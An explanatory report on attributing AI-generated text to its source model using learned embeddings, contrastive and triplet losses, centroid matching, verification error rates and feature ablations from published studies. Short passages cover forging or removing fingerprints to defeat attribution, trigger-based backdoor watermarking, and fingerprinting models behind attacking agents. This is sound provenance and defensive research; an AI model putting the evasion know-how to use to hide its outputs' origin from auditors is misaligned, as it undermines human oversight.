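# Learned embeddings as fingerprints for identifying which AI model produced an output

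## What does it mean to identify a model from its output?

Model attribution is the task of working out which AI model, called the generator, produced a given text or image. Generators leave regularities in their outputs, such as word choices in text or pixel statistics in images, and a neural network can learn to detect them. One way to identify the generator is to train a network to turn each output into a list of numbers, so that outputs from the same generator get similar lists, and then compare a new output's list with stored lists from known generators.

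Suppose an auditor has one paragraph of text and knows that one of five chat models wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied almost exactly this problem with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. They collected 11,000 replies from each model to the same prompts, trained a network on 10,000 of each model's replies and tested it on the remaining 1,000. The network identified the right model for 97.1% of the test texts, compared with 20% for random guessing.

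So the traces exist, at least between models from five different companies, but it is less clear what the auditor can do with the answer. A provider who disputes it will ask how often the method is wrong, whether another expert would get the same result, and whether someone tampered with the paragraph.

Auditors share this problem with cyberattack investigators and model owners. Investigators want to know which model drives an attacking agent. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the defender sees only the requests that arrive at the target and the commands that run there. Model owners want to show that somebody else's product runs on a copy of their model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Miqu, a model that leaked on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024.

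### From a paragraph to a point in space

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text or image. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, several hundred numbers locate a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, where the same geometry applies.

To compare two embeddings, most systems use the cosine of the angle between them. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it as

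cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of the vector a. The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction counts.

Suppose the encoder gives two numbers for each text, so that each text can be drawn as an arrow from the middle of a page. On average, texts by model A point at 20 degrees, texts by model B at 80 degrees, and texts by the other three candidates at 110, 140 and 160 degrees. The auditor's paragraph points at 30 degrees. Its cosine with A is cos 10° = 0.98 and with B is cos 50° = 0.64, so A is the best match.

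Whether that match means anything depends on how the encoder was trained. Many encoders place texts by topic, so two paragraphs about salmon would land close together whoever wrote them. An auditor needs an encoder that maps documents to vectors so that distance reflects authorship rather than subject matter. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes such encoders. Their training data often come from human authors, yet their vectors also separate language models from one another.

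Published attribution results come from three kinds of system, and a number obtained with one says little about the others:

- An *ordinary classifier* outputs a label from a fixed list. The network of Sun and colleagues belongs here: they took an existing text encoder, added a layer with one output per candidate and trained the whole for the five-way choice. It computes vectors along the way, but its training rewards correct labels and not useful distances.
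- A *general-purpose embedding* comes from an encoder that somebody built for other uses, such as search. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, took vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small without retraining it and fed them to logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It picked the right one of eight models 66.04% of the time.
- *Metric learning* trains the encoder itself so that distance reflects a chosen relation, in this case "made by the same generator". This is the closest to what people mean by a learned fingerprint, but much of the published evidence comes from the other two.

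### Enrolment, identification and verification

The terms for the procedure of using embeddings come from biometrics. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the biometric procedure with a phone that unlocks by fingerprint. On first use, in a step called enrolment, the owner presses a finger to the sensor several times and the phone stores a mathematical summary called the template. Later, the phone computes a new template, calculates a similarity score between the two, and unlocks if the score is above a set threshold.

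To enrol a generator, the auditor runs a batch of its outputs through the encoder and stores the vectors, or often only their average, the centroid. The arrows at 20 and 80 degrees above are centroids. Pasquini and colleagues match attackers' text similarly, but without a learned encoder. They build each vector from n-grams, short runs of characters or words, subtract a common centre from it and from every stored template, and choose the template with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Subtracting the centre removes what all the models' texts share, so the angle between vectors reflects their differences.

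With generators enrolled, the auditor can perform either identification or verification. Identification means choosing the most likely generator from a list, such as deciding which of five models wrote an output. Verification means accepting or rejecting the claim that one named generator made the output, such as a provider's claim that model A wrote it.

Identification also depends on whether the list is complete. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Biometrics Glossary* (2006) defines identification as closed-set when the person is known to be in the database and open-set when the person may not be. Suppose a sixth model, which nobody enrolled, writes a paragraph whose embedding points at 250 degrees. The nearest centroid is at 160 degrees, so the cosine similarity is cos 90° = 0. A closed-set system will still return that centroid's model, because it cannot answer "none of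 these". An open-set system needs a similarity threshold below which it names no model. Modarres and colleagues note that most earlier work treats attribution as a closed-set problem.

Verification can also be hard. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, a paper on images, consider a provider that gets one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) certified and later serves a cheaper, very similar one under the same name. If the auditor has enrolled only the certified checkpoint, it has to set the threshold from genuine outputs alone, with no examples from the substitute.

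### Three uses of the word "fingerprint"

Researchers use "fingerprint" for at least three things.

A *passive fingerprint* is a statistical trace that a generator leaves in its ordinary outputs without anyone deliberately adding it. The auditor has only the paragraph to work from, so identification depends on whether it contains enough of this trace. In the rest of this report, "fingerprint" alone means a passive fingerprint.

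A *probe fingerprint* consists of a model's answers to questions that the examiner chose. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) calls this the active line of research because its methods choose their own inputs. The best-known example is *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024). Its closed-set classifier sends up to eight questions to an application and tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. A second version uses contrastive learning, a form of metric learning, to turn the answers into a vector that the examiner can store and match later. The embedding methods therefore overlap with those used in the passive case, although the evidence differs. Asking a model for its name works badly. In the same paper, openchat_3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, named DeepMind.

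A *content fingerprint* identifies a particular item, not its maker. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for recording where media come from, defines it as a set of properties computable from content "that identifies the content or near duplicates of it". If an image has lost its record of origin, searching a database for its content fingerprint may recover the record, but only if someone stored the image or a near-copy beforehand. A passive fingerprint, by contrast, should work on a paragraph that nobody has seen before.

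The distinction between passive and probe fingerprints is not always clear. Pasquini and colleagues class their method in *Say Shibboleth* as passive because the defenders cannot prompt the attacking agent. But the defenders build decoy services that release credentials only after the agent has written something, such as a change record, so they still choose what kind of text they get. Some authors also use "fingerprint" for a secret trigger that an owner trains into a model so that it gives a telltale reply. Liu and colleagues point out that others call the same mechanism "backdoor watermarking". "Watermark" is the better word, since the owner adds the trigger on purpose.

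A watermark here is any signal that someone deliberately puts into a model or its outputs to make them recognizable later. Signed metadata is a digitally signed record of origin that accompanies a file. A valid signature shows that the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, but not that its contents are true (C2PA, 2025).

Metadata and watermarks, when present, are usually better evidence than a passive fingerprint, but they are often absent. The EU's code of practice on AI transparency calls on signatories to use both, but it exempts free-form text from the metadata duty and texts of under 200 tokens (word pieces) from the watermark duty, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A compliant provider can therefore produce a short plain paragraph with neither. Watermarks also need the cooperation of whoever runs the model.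 *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that outside clients who want to check a service they do not trust cannot add a watermark to somebody else's model.

### Measuring the errors

Accuracy is the share of outputs for which a system names the right generator. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one in five for five equally common candidates and one in eight for eight. The classifier of Sun and colleagues and the general-purpose embedding that Modarres and colleagues tested both do about five times as well as chance. Yet the classifier errs on about 3 texts in 100 and the embedding on 34. (The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the gap is not a fair measure of the two methods.)

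Accuracy is a suitable measure for closed-set identification. Verification can fail in two ways, and one is usually more serious than the other. A false acceptance occurs when the system attributes an output from another source to the claimed generator, and the false acceptance rate is the share of outputs from other sources that the system accepts. In NSTC's example with people, Frank claims to be John and the system accepts the claim. A false rejection occurs when the system rejects a genuine output from the claimed generator, just as it might reject John's claim to be John.

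Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the auditor attributes a paragraph to model A when its cosine with A's centroid is at least 0.90. A genuine but slightly unusual paragraph by A, at 35 degrees, scores 0.97 and passes. A paragraph by an unknown model, at 40 degrees, scores 0.94 and also passes, which is a false acceptance. A threshold of 0.98 would reject both paragraphs. The best threshold depends on the use. For a phone, NIST suggests that one false acceptance in 10,000 attempts might be reasonable, but an accusation against a named company may call for a different balance.

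Researchers often summarize performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of genuine claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the threshold moves. Google's *Classification*, a page from its machine-learning course, describes the area more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1.0.

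Yao and Juarez report a mean AUROC of 99.30% for verifying one image checkpoint against close substitutes. Their system scores images by how well a network reconstructs hidden pixels, rather than by using an embedding. The AUROC means that in about 7 of 1,000 random pairs of one genuine and one substitute image, the substitute scores at least as well. It does not give the false acceptance rate at the threshold an auditor actually uses. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting performance at a fixed ceiling on false acceptances, which seems more useful to anyone who has to act on a single result.

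### What "verifiable" demands

An identification is a verifiable result, rather than a good guess, when someone who does not trust the auditor can check it, which requires at least three things.

*Known error rates.* A passive fingerprint yields a score rather than the pass-or-fail result of a digital signature, and Liu and colleagues describe attribution from such evidence as "probabilistic rather than cryptographically guaranteed". The value of a match as evidence therefore depends entirely on how often matches of that strength are wrong, measured on material like the item in dispute. The 97.1% above does not give the auditor this error rate, because it comes from a test in which the correct model was always one of the five candidates. That test cannot show how often the system would wrongly attribute text to one of the five when none of them produced it.

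Identifying a model from its output requires a procedure that others can repeat. NIST notes that international standards fix nearly everything in its biometric tests, from how samples are chosen to how rates are computed, so that results are comparable across laboratories. To repeat an identification made with a learned embedding, a second party would need the same encoder, the same enrolled outputs or new ones from the same version of each generator, and the same threshold, set before anyone looked at the disputed output.

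*Resistance to deliberate attack.* Removal means altering an output so that it no longer matches its true generator, and forgery means altering it so that it matches a chosen wrong one. In verification, removal causes a deliberate false rejection and forgery a deliberate false acceptance, so error rates measured on test data that nobody has tampered with do not cover them. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) argues that anyone with access to a model can also derive its passive fingerprint and then falsely claim to own the model. Even a flawless match between a text and a model does not establish who owns the model.

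Repeatability conflicts with resistance to attack, because if the whole procedure is public, a forger can run it and adjust an output until it passes. Yao and Juarez make the test depend on a secret key held by the verifier, and they report that forgery and removal then succeed about 1% of the time or less. But an opposing expert without the key cannot rerun the test, and the protection is lost if the key leaks.

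## How is an embedding trained so that outputs of one model cluster together?

Identifying a model by the direction of its texts' embeddings requires an encoder that gives each model's texts a distinct direction. General-purpose encoders do this badly. Rezaei, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *CLULab-UofA at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, took a ready-made sentence encoder, averaged its vectors for each of six sources (five language models and human writers), and assigned each test text to the source with the most similar average. This method got 29% right, compared with 17% for random guessing. They then trained the same encoder on labelled texts to move texts from the same source closer together and added a small classifier, which raised accuracy to 80%.

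### From shared prompts to stored centroids

Training requires texts known to come from a particular model, so researchers usually run the models themselves. They give every model the same prompts, because if one model wrote only about football and another only about cooking, an encoder could separate them by subject and learn nothing about either model. For *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) had seven open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, write an article for each of 41,426 headlines from the news site HuffPost, covering 42 subjects. With the original human-written articles, the dataset contained about 331,000 texts. They used 80% for training and the rest for validation and testing.

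Next, the researchers group the texts into pairs or triplets. A triplet consists of an *anchor*, a *positive* (another text by the anchor's generator) and a *negative* (a text by a different generator). The training part of OpenTuringBench has about 264,000 texts in eight categories, which allows roughly two quadrillion triplets, so the researchers need a way to choose among them.

The encoder then computes an embedding for each text by splitting it into tokens, computing a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding tokens, and averaging these vectors. It uses the same weights for every text in a triplet. For images, an image encoder computes the embedding, and the rest of the process is much the same.

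The training program uses the resulting vectors to compute a *loss*, a number that is high when the vectors are in the wrong arrangement. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the loss, adjusts the weights to lower it, and goes on to the next batch. Every change to the weights moves the embeddings of all texts, including those not yet written, which is why the clusters can extend to new outputs.

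When training ends, the researchers freeze the encoder, enrol each generator by storing its centroid, and match a new output with embedding h to the nearest one:

k* = the k for which d(h, c_k) is smallest

where c_k is the centroid of generator k and d is a distance. The centroids are useless without the encoder that produced them. A second encoder, trained on the same texts from a different random start, will generally give them other coordinates.

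### Three losses

The oldest of the common losses works on pairs. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trace it to work by Hadsell and colleagues from 2006. In its usual form, the *pairwise contrastive loss* is

L = ½ · [ y · d² + (1 − y) · max(0, m − d)² ]

where d is the distance between the two embeddings, y is 1 if one generator wrote both texts and 0 if not, and m is a chosen margin. Two texts by the same generator add to the loss until they coincide. Two texts by different generators add to it only while they are closer than m.

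The *triplet loss* compares two distances and ignores their absolute size:

L = max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + λ, 0 )

Here a, p and n are the embeddings of the anchor, positive and negative, and λ is again a margin. The loss is zero when the negative is at least λ farther from the anchor than the positive is.

In a two-dimensional example with a margin of 0.5, the anchor is at (1, 0), the positive at (0.8, 0.6) and the negative at (0.6, 0.8). The Euclidean distance from anchor to positive is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.632, and from anchor to negative √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.894. The loss is 0.632 − 0.894 + 0.5 = 0.238. The positive is already nearer, so a nearest-neighbour match would be correct, but the loss is above 0 because the gap of 0.262 is smaller than the margin. If training then moves the positive to (0.96, 0.28) and the negative to (0, 1), the distances become 0.283 and 1.414. Because 0.283 − 1.414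 + 0.5 is negative, the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer affects the encoder.

Many systems use cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b), instead of Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, both distances rank neighbours in the same order, but the same margin has a different effect with each. With cosine distance and the same margin, the first loss would be 0.3.

The *supervised contrastive loss*, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, uses a whole batch at once. For an anchor with embedding z_i it is

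L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ_p log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

All vectors have length 1. The first sum runs over P(i), the set of other texts in the batch by the anchor's generator, and the sum in the denominator runs over every text in the batch except the anchor. τ controls how strongly the closest texts dominate. The loss falls as texts by the anchor's generator account for more of the total similarity. Khosla and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of the triplet loss, which uses one positive and one negative per anchor, while theirs uses many of each.

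Applied to the three points above, the losses come out as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from anchor to positive | 0.632 | 0.283 |
| Distance from anchor to negative | 0.894 | 1.414 |
| Triplet loss (λ = 0.5) | 0.238 | 0 |
| Pairwise loss, both pairs added (m = 1) | 0.206 | 0.040 |
| Supervised contrastive loss for the anchor (τ = 0.1) | 0.127 | 0.00007 |

Only the pairwise loss still changes the embedding appreciably at the end, because it keeps pulling the positive towards the anchor. This matters for verification because a triplet loss depends only on the difference between the positive and negative distances, so it treats 0.2 and 0.8 the same as 0.9 and 1.5. Two generators can therefore both satisfy it while their texts scatter very differently around their centroids, and it doesn't help an auditor set a single acceptance threshold for every generator. The pairwise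 loss does fix a scale, with a target distance of 0 for texts from the same generator and m or more for texts from different ones.

### WhosAI: a worked system

La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli (2024), in *Is Contrasting All You Need?*, built WhosAI, a complete system of this kind. Its encoder is BERT, a 110-million-parameter network that reads up to 512 tokens and outputs 768 numbers per text. They trained it with a triplet loss on cosine distance for 30,000 steps of 32 texts each, which took about eight hours on a consumer graphics card. They then matched new texts to the nearest centroid. They also tried three refinements.

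*Mining hard pairs.* Most random triplets soon have a loss of zero, and computing them wastes time. WhosAI therefore looks within each batch for pairs that are still in the wrong order or close to it. For each anchor it keeps a negative only if

d(a, n) < (distance of the farthest positive) + ε

and a positive only if

d(a, p) > (distance of the nearest negative) − ε

Suppose an anchor's positives lie at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, its negatives at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and ε is 0.1. The negative at 0.6 is kept because it is below 0.8 (0.7 + 0.1), and the positive at 0.7 is kept because it is above 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1). The other four are discarded. The supervised contrastive loss does not need this selection step. Khosla and colleagues show that hard pairs automatically contribute more to its gradient, which is used to update the model's weights.

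*A growing margin.* A large margin early on would produce violent updates to an encoder that can hardly tell the generators apart. WhosAI starts at 0.1 and adds 0.025 every 750 steps:

λ(t) = 0.1 + 0.025 · ⌊t / 750⌋

(The formula printed in the paper uses the remainder of t divided by 750, but the surrounding text implies the whole-number quotient.) By the end the margin is just under 1.1, which is about the largest average cosine distance possible between eleven categories. Two categories can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the average cosine among eleven directions cannot fall below −0.1, which is a cosine distance of 1.1. In the main experiment with eleven categories, texts from different sources had an average cosine of −0.012, so they were roughly at right angles. Texts from the same source averaged 0.938.

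La Cava and colleagues tried to make the encoder less dependent on single words by deleting each token of a training text with a probability of 5%. This did not help, as the score hardly changed (from 0.990 to 0.989) and the average cosine between different sources rose to 0.028. They suspect that the deletions removed tokens that distinguish the generators. Deleting whole spans did slightly worse.

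The scores come from TuringBench, a collection of 200,000 news articles by human journalists and 19 generators, including GPT-1, several sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of texts assigned to a generator that it really wrote) and recall (the share of a generator's texts that were assigned to it) into one number between 0 and 1. WhosAI's headline F1 of 0.990 is for eleven categories (humans and the largest model of each of ten architectures). With all 20 categories, its F1 was 0.76 to 0.78. La Cava and colleagues compare the 0.990 with the 0.811 of the best entry on the TuringBench leaderboard, a classifier built on the encoder RoBERTa, but the classifier's score is for all 20 categories. On that full task, WhosAI scored lower than the classifier and gave different sizes of the same architecture nearly identical centroids.

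No generator in TuringBench is newer than 2020, so these numbers are out of date. For OpenTuringBench, which uses models from late 2023 and 2024, La Cava and Tagarelli kept the triplet loss and the nearest centroid but replaced BERT with Longformer, which can read longer articles. On test articles produced like the training articles, the F1 over eight categories was 0.997. It fell to 0.838 when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1.0. It was still 0.995 when they replaced the 7 or 8 billion parameter versions of Llama and Qwen with versions of about 70 billion, which helps someone trying to identify the model family but not someone trying to identify the exact model. The F1 was 0.871 when the models rewrote their own articles and 0.286 when they revised human articles.

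### Relations between models in the loss

WhosAI's loss treats every wrong generator alike, whether it is a sibling of the right one or a human journalist. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, instead build a family tree into the training. For a text by some model, they want similarity to fall in this order:

same model > same company > any other language model > human

The method computes a contrastive loss for each step in the order and adds these losses to that of a small classifier that only separates human from machine text. It matches a new text by taking a vote among the nearest stored texts, so a generator that writes in several distinct styles doesn't have to be represented by a single average vector. This requires storing every reference vector.

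DeTeCtive reached an F1 of 0.831 on TuringBench's attribution task. La Cava and Tagarelli retrained it on OpenTuringBench, where it tied with their own detector on ordinary articles and beat it at temperature 1.0, scoring 0.886. Its score fell to 0.742 on the larger Llama and Qwen models, although a loss that accounts for model families might have been expected to help there.

### The choice of pairs decides what the encoder learns

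These formulas require only that positives lie nearer to the anchor than negatives do. None of them has a term for style or generator, so the encoder can use any feature of the text that meets this requirement. If the positives tend to share the anchor's topic and the negatives do not, topic is the easiest feature to use, and the encoder learns it.

Wegmann and colleagues measured the effect with human authors on Reddit. They took 210,000 anchors, each with a positive by the same author, and varied only the source of the negative: a random place, the same forum, or the same conversation. People in one conversation mostly discuss the same thing, so a negative from there removes the topic cue. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

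| Negatives in training | Tested on random negatives | Tested on same-conversation negatives |
|---|---|---|
| None (encoder without this training) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The encoder trained on random negatives has the best score in the table but is worse at detecting authorship than the encoder trained within conversations. Most of its advantage disappears when topic no longer predicts the author, while the other encoder scores about the same on both tests. A published attribution score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else, apart from the author, differed between the test texts.

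Controlling for topic is easy with language models, because a researcher can give every generator the same prompt. The strictest triplet takes its negative from the same prompt as the anchor and its positive from a different prompt. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the anchor is a human-written guide to the racing game Forza Motorsport, the positive is a human-written text about perfume, and the negative is a ChatGPT text about Forza Motorsport. An encoder that grouped texts by topic would wrongly place the anchor closer to the negative than to the positive.

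Within each batch, WhosAI compared the anchor with the least similar text from the same source and the most similar text from any other source, without selecting by topic. If an encoder starts out sorting by topic, the hardest pairs are texts from the same source on different topics and texts from different sources on the same topic. Early in training, mining for hard pairs therefore has nearly the same effect as controlling for topic, but only if the batch contains such pairs. TuringBench has 200,000 articles, with 20 for each headline. If WhosAI drew its batches of 32 at random, a given anchor would meet another article on its own headline about once in 340 batches. Shared prompts still helped, because they made positives no more likely than negatives to share the anchor's topic, but they would seldom have supplied the strictest test, a negative on the same headline as the anchor.

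*Fast, Interpretable AI-Generated Text Detection Using Style Embeddings* (Socolof and Kacholia) applies the Reddit method directly, treating two texts as part of the same conversation if they answer the same prompt. In its results, the nearest neighbours of a chatty human answer about history were chatty human answers about biology and science fiction. But the paper separated only human from AI text, not one model from another. Same-prompt negatives are also less useful when a prompt has only one sensible answer, because the negative can be identical to the anchor.

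Topic is the best-known shortcut, but an encoder can also use length. In TuringBench, articles average 101 words for one Facebook translation model and 416 for the large version of XLNet, so an encoder could classify many texts by length alone. In the eleven-category test, WhosAI did worst on the three generators with the shortest texts, with F1 scores of 0.960 to 0.984, compared with at least 0.99 for every other category. Short texts may contain less evidence of their source, or they may be the only ones that could not be identified by length. The published results cannot separate these explanations.

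Genre can act in the same way. Every pair in OpenTuringBench consists of news articles, so training never penalised features that distinguish the models only in news. When La Cava and Tagarelli tested on essays by the same seven models, F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.510.

### Borrowing style from human authors

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to train on so many authors and topics that no shortcut works for all of them. Researchers don't have millions of language models to train on, so Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, trained an encoder on comments by five million Reddit users. Positives were samples one person wrote at different times, often months or years apart, so the subject would usually have changed. Negatives came from different people.

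The training data for this encoder included no machine text, yet the encoder separated language models from human writers and from one another much more clearly than an encoder trained on meaning did. To enrol a model, Rivera Soto and colleagues need only a handful of its texts, each about as long as a social media post. Style becomes visible only over a longer sample, so the encoder uses a learned rule to combine the texts into a single vector. Vectors are then matched by cosine similarity.

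They also trained a version further on machine-generated text, treating each variant of the older models GPT-2 and OPT as a separate author. They took all the prompts from two political forums and cut every text at the last full sentence before the 128th token, which removes topic and length as cues.

The approach suits an auditor who has few samples or faces a model that did not exist when the encoder was trained. However, it assumes that the features that distinguish people also distinguish models. Some of these features are slight. For example, Wegmann and colleagues found that their style encoder was sensitive to whether a writer used straight or curly apostrophes, which a word processor can change without anyone noticing.

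### What a classifier would do instead

An ordinary classifier, with one output per generator, is closer to all this than it looks. Its last layer holds a vector w_k for each generator k and turns the embedding h of a text into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(w_k · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, −log p(k), where k is the true generator. The vectors w_k serve as centroids. Training adjusts them together with the encoder, whereas a metric-learning system computes its centroids after training, from whatever texts are available.

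The classifier is simpler to train because it needs no pairs, margin or miner, and its training objective directly matches closed-set identification. Metric learning can fail in more ways. Wegmann and colleagues had to repeat 5 of their 18 training runs from another random start because the runs had learned nothing. But a classifier will also use topic or length as a shortcut if either predicts the generator in its training data, and it has no equivalent of choosing negatives to block a particular shortcut.

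La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled comparison of accuracy in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*. They trained XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder, both contrastively and as a classifier on news articles in 18 languages by humans and seven older models. The contrastive version reached an average F1 of 0.90 and the classifier 0.84. English was the hardest language for both, with scores of 0.78 and 0.65 respectively. But a classifier built on Qwen3-4B, a network about seven times larger, reached 0.93. Some other comparisons favor contrastive training, and others favor classifiers.

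| Source and test | Metric learning | Ordinary classifier | Encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 18 languages, 8 categories | F1 0.90 | F1 0.84 | Same |
| La Cava and colleagues, TuringBench, 20 categories | F1 0.76–0.78 | F1 0.80 | Both BERT |
| Guo and colleagues, TuringBench | F1 0.831 | F1 0.811 | Closely related |
| La Cava and Tagarelli, OpenTuringBench, 8 categories | F1 0.997 | F1 0.986–0.990 | Different |
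| Rezaei and colleagues, 6 categories | 80% correct | 72% correct | Different |

The system in the last row combines the two approaches by training the encoder with the triplet loss and then adding a classifier. Khosla and colleagues do the same with photographs of objects, and gained 0.8 percentage points over the best cross-entropy result for the same network. On this evidence, metric learning usually raises accuracy by a few points and sometimes lowers it by a few, so accuracy alone would hardly justify the extra work.

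The better argument for an embedding is that an auditor can add a new model without retraining. A classifier needs another output class and another round of training, whereas with an embedding the auditor can compute a centroid from the new model's outputs alone. The second version of LLMmap stores vectors for this reason. However, the encoder may not give an unfamiliar model a region of its own. Guo and colleagues add new texts to their database without retraining, while La Cava and Tagarelli list the need to retrain for each new model as a limitation of their detector.

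An embedding also lets the auditor measure the distance to one named generator alone, as verification requires. The studies above mostly scored the choice of the best match from a complete list of candidates instead. WhosAI's results for GPT-2 XL, its weakest category, give a rough idea of the false attributions such scores imply. A precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.970 on 993 texts that GPT-2 XL wrote mean that WhosAI wrongly attributed to GPT-2 XL about 51 of the 9,688 texts from other sources, or 0.5%. The true source was always among the candidates, as in the five-model test of Sun and colleagues.

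## What in a text gives its model away, and how accurate is the match?

An auditor can't tell from a high score which features of a text identified its model. Two teams, Sun and colleagues and Modarres and colleagues, broke texts down to find these features. Neither team used metric learning, so their results show what an encoder could learn from a text, but not how much of it a metric-learning system would learn.

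### Taking the text apart

Sun and colleagues took their prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic conversations. Their classifier read up to the first 512 tokens of each reply and used LLM2vec, a text encoder made from a large language model. Replacing LLM2vec with BERT, the much smaller encoder used in WhosAI, lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 91.1%, about tripling the number of errors.

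To find what in a text identifies its model, they altered every text in one way and trained a new classifier on the altered texts. Each score therefore measures how much information about the model remains after the alteration, not how well the original classifier performs on altered text.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy on five chat models |
|---|---|
| The original reply | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
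| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

Shuffling the words in each text lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 88.9%. Sun and colleagues call this loss minimal and conclude that word choice carries much of the fingerprint. But the error rate more than doubled, so word order contributes something too.

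Many of the words and phrases that identify a model are ordinary connectives. A logistic regression using only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Its weights show that it relied on terms including "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models did. None of these words is tied to a topic, so a classifier that relies on them has a good chance of working on subjects absent from its training data.

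Letter frequencies are far less useful for identifying the model, because all five models use each letter about equally often. Accuracy with shuffled letters is still 39.1%, nearly twice the chance level. This may be partly because shuffling letters doesn't change the length of a reply.

To test formatting, Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with "xxx" and kept only bold and italic type, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many replies with no bold type or headers, while the other models used them more often. Formatting is a strong clue, but it disappears when someone pastes a reply into a plain-text email. Most of the information it provides is also in the words. When Sun and colleagues told four open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) to answer in plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

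Those four models also give a hint of where the fingerprint comes from. Their base versions, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions, were harder to tell apart, at 87.3%. With formatting alone the figure was 38.5% for the base versions and 77.7% for the finished ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of what identifies a chat model therefore seems to arise in the last stage of its training. (The comparison is not a clean one, because the base models continued web pages instead of answering UltraChat prompts.)

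Models also differ in the content they include. Sun and colleagues had another model condense each reply into a one-paragraph summary, which removed the original wording and layout. A classifier still identified the source of 58.1% of the summaries. They also had a language model compare pairs of unlabeled replies, and it described GPT-4o's as detailed and descriptive and Claude's as short and direct.

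Grammar is another source of evidence. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) in texts of about 300 to 500 words, then gave the counts to a classifier built from decision trees. The classifier separated human writers, ChatGPT and Claude with an average F1 of 0.911, and human writers, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5 with 0.940. These scores are not directly comparable with the accuracies above, because three sources are easier to separate than five or eight. Surprisingly, chat models used parts of speech in slightly more human proportions than base models did, but their texts were easier to detect as machine-written.

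### Why word counts can beat an embedding

Modarres and colleagues used newer models, one from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same 799 open-ended prompts once, which gave about 6,400 texts. The team split the prompts into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training a classifier on the other four. All eight answers to a prompt stayed in the same part, so no test prompt appeared in the training data. The classifier had about 640 training texts per model, compared with 10,000 in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

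| Features | What they contain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and length | Headings, lists, punctuation, sentence counts | 52.42% |
| Style and grammar | Variety of vocabulary, function words, parts of speech | 60.72% |
| General-purpose embedding | 1,536 numbers from text-embedding-3-small | 66.04% |
| Word and character frequencies | Words, word pairs, runs of three to five characters | 80.07% |
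| All four together | | 81.41% |
| Random guessing | | 12.5% |

All the features together scored only 1.3 percentage points higher than the word and character frequencies alone, so the other sets mostly repeat information already in the frequencies. Replacing the simple classifier with a small neural network raised the embedding to 68.10%, while the frequencies stayed at 79.74%, so the choice of classifier does not explain the embedding's weak result.

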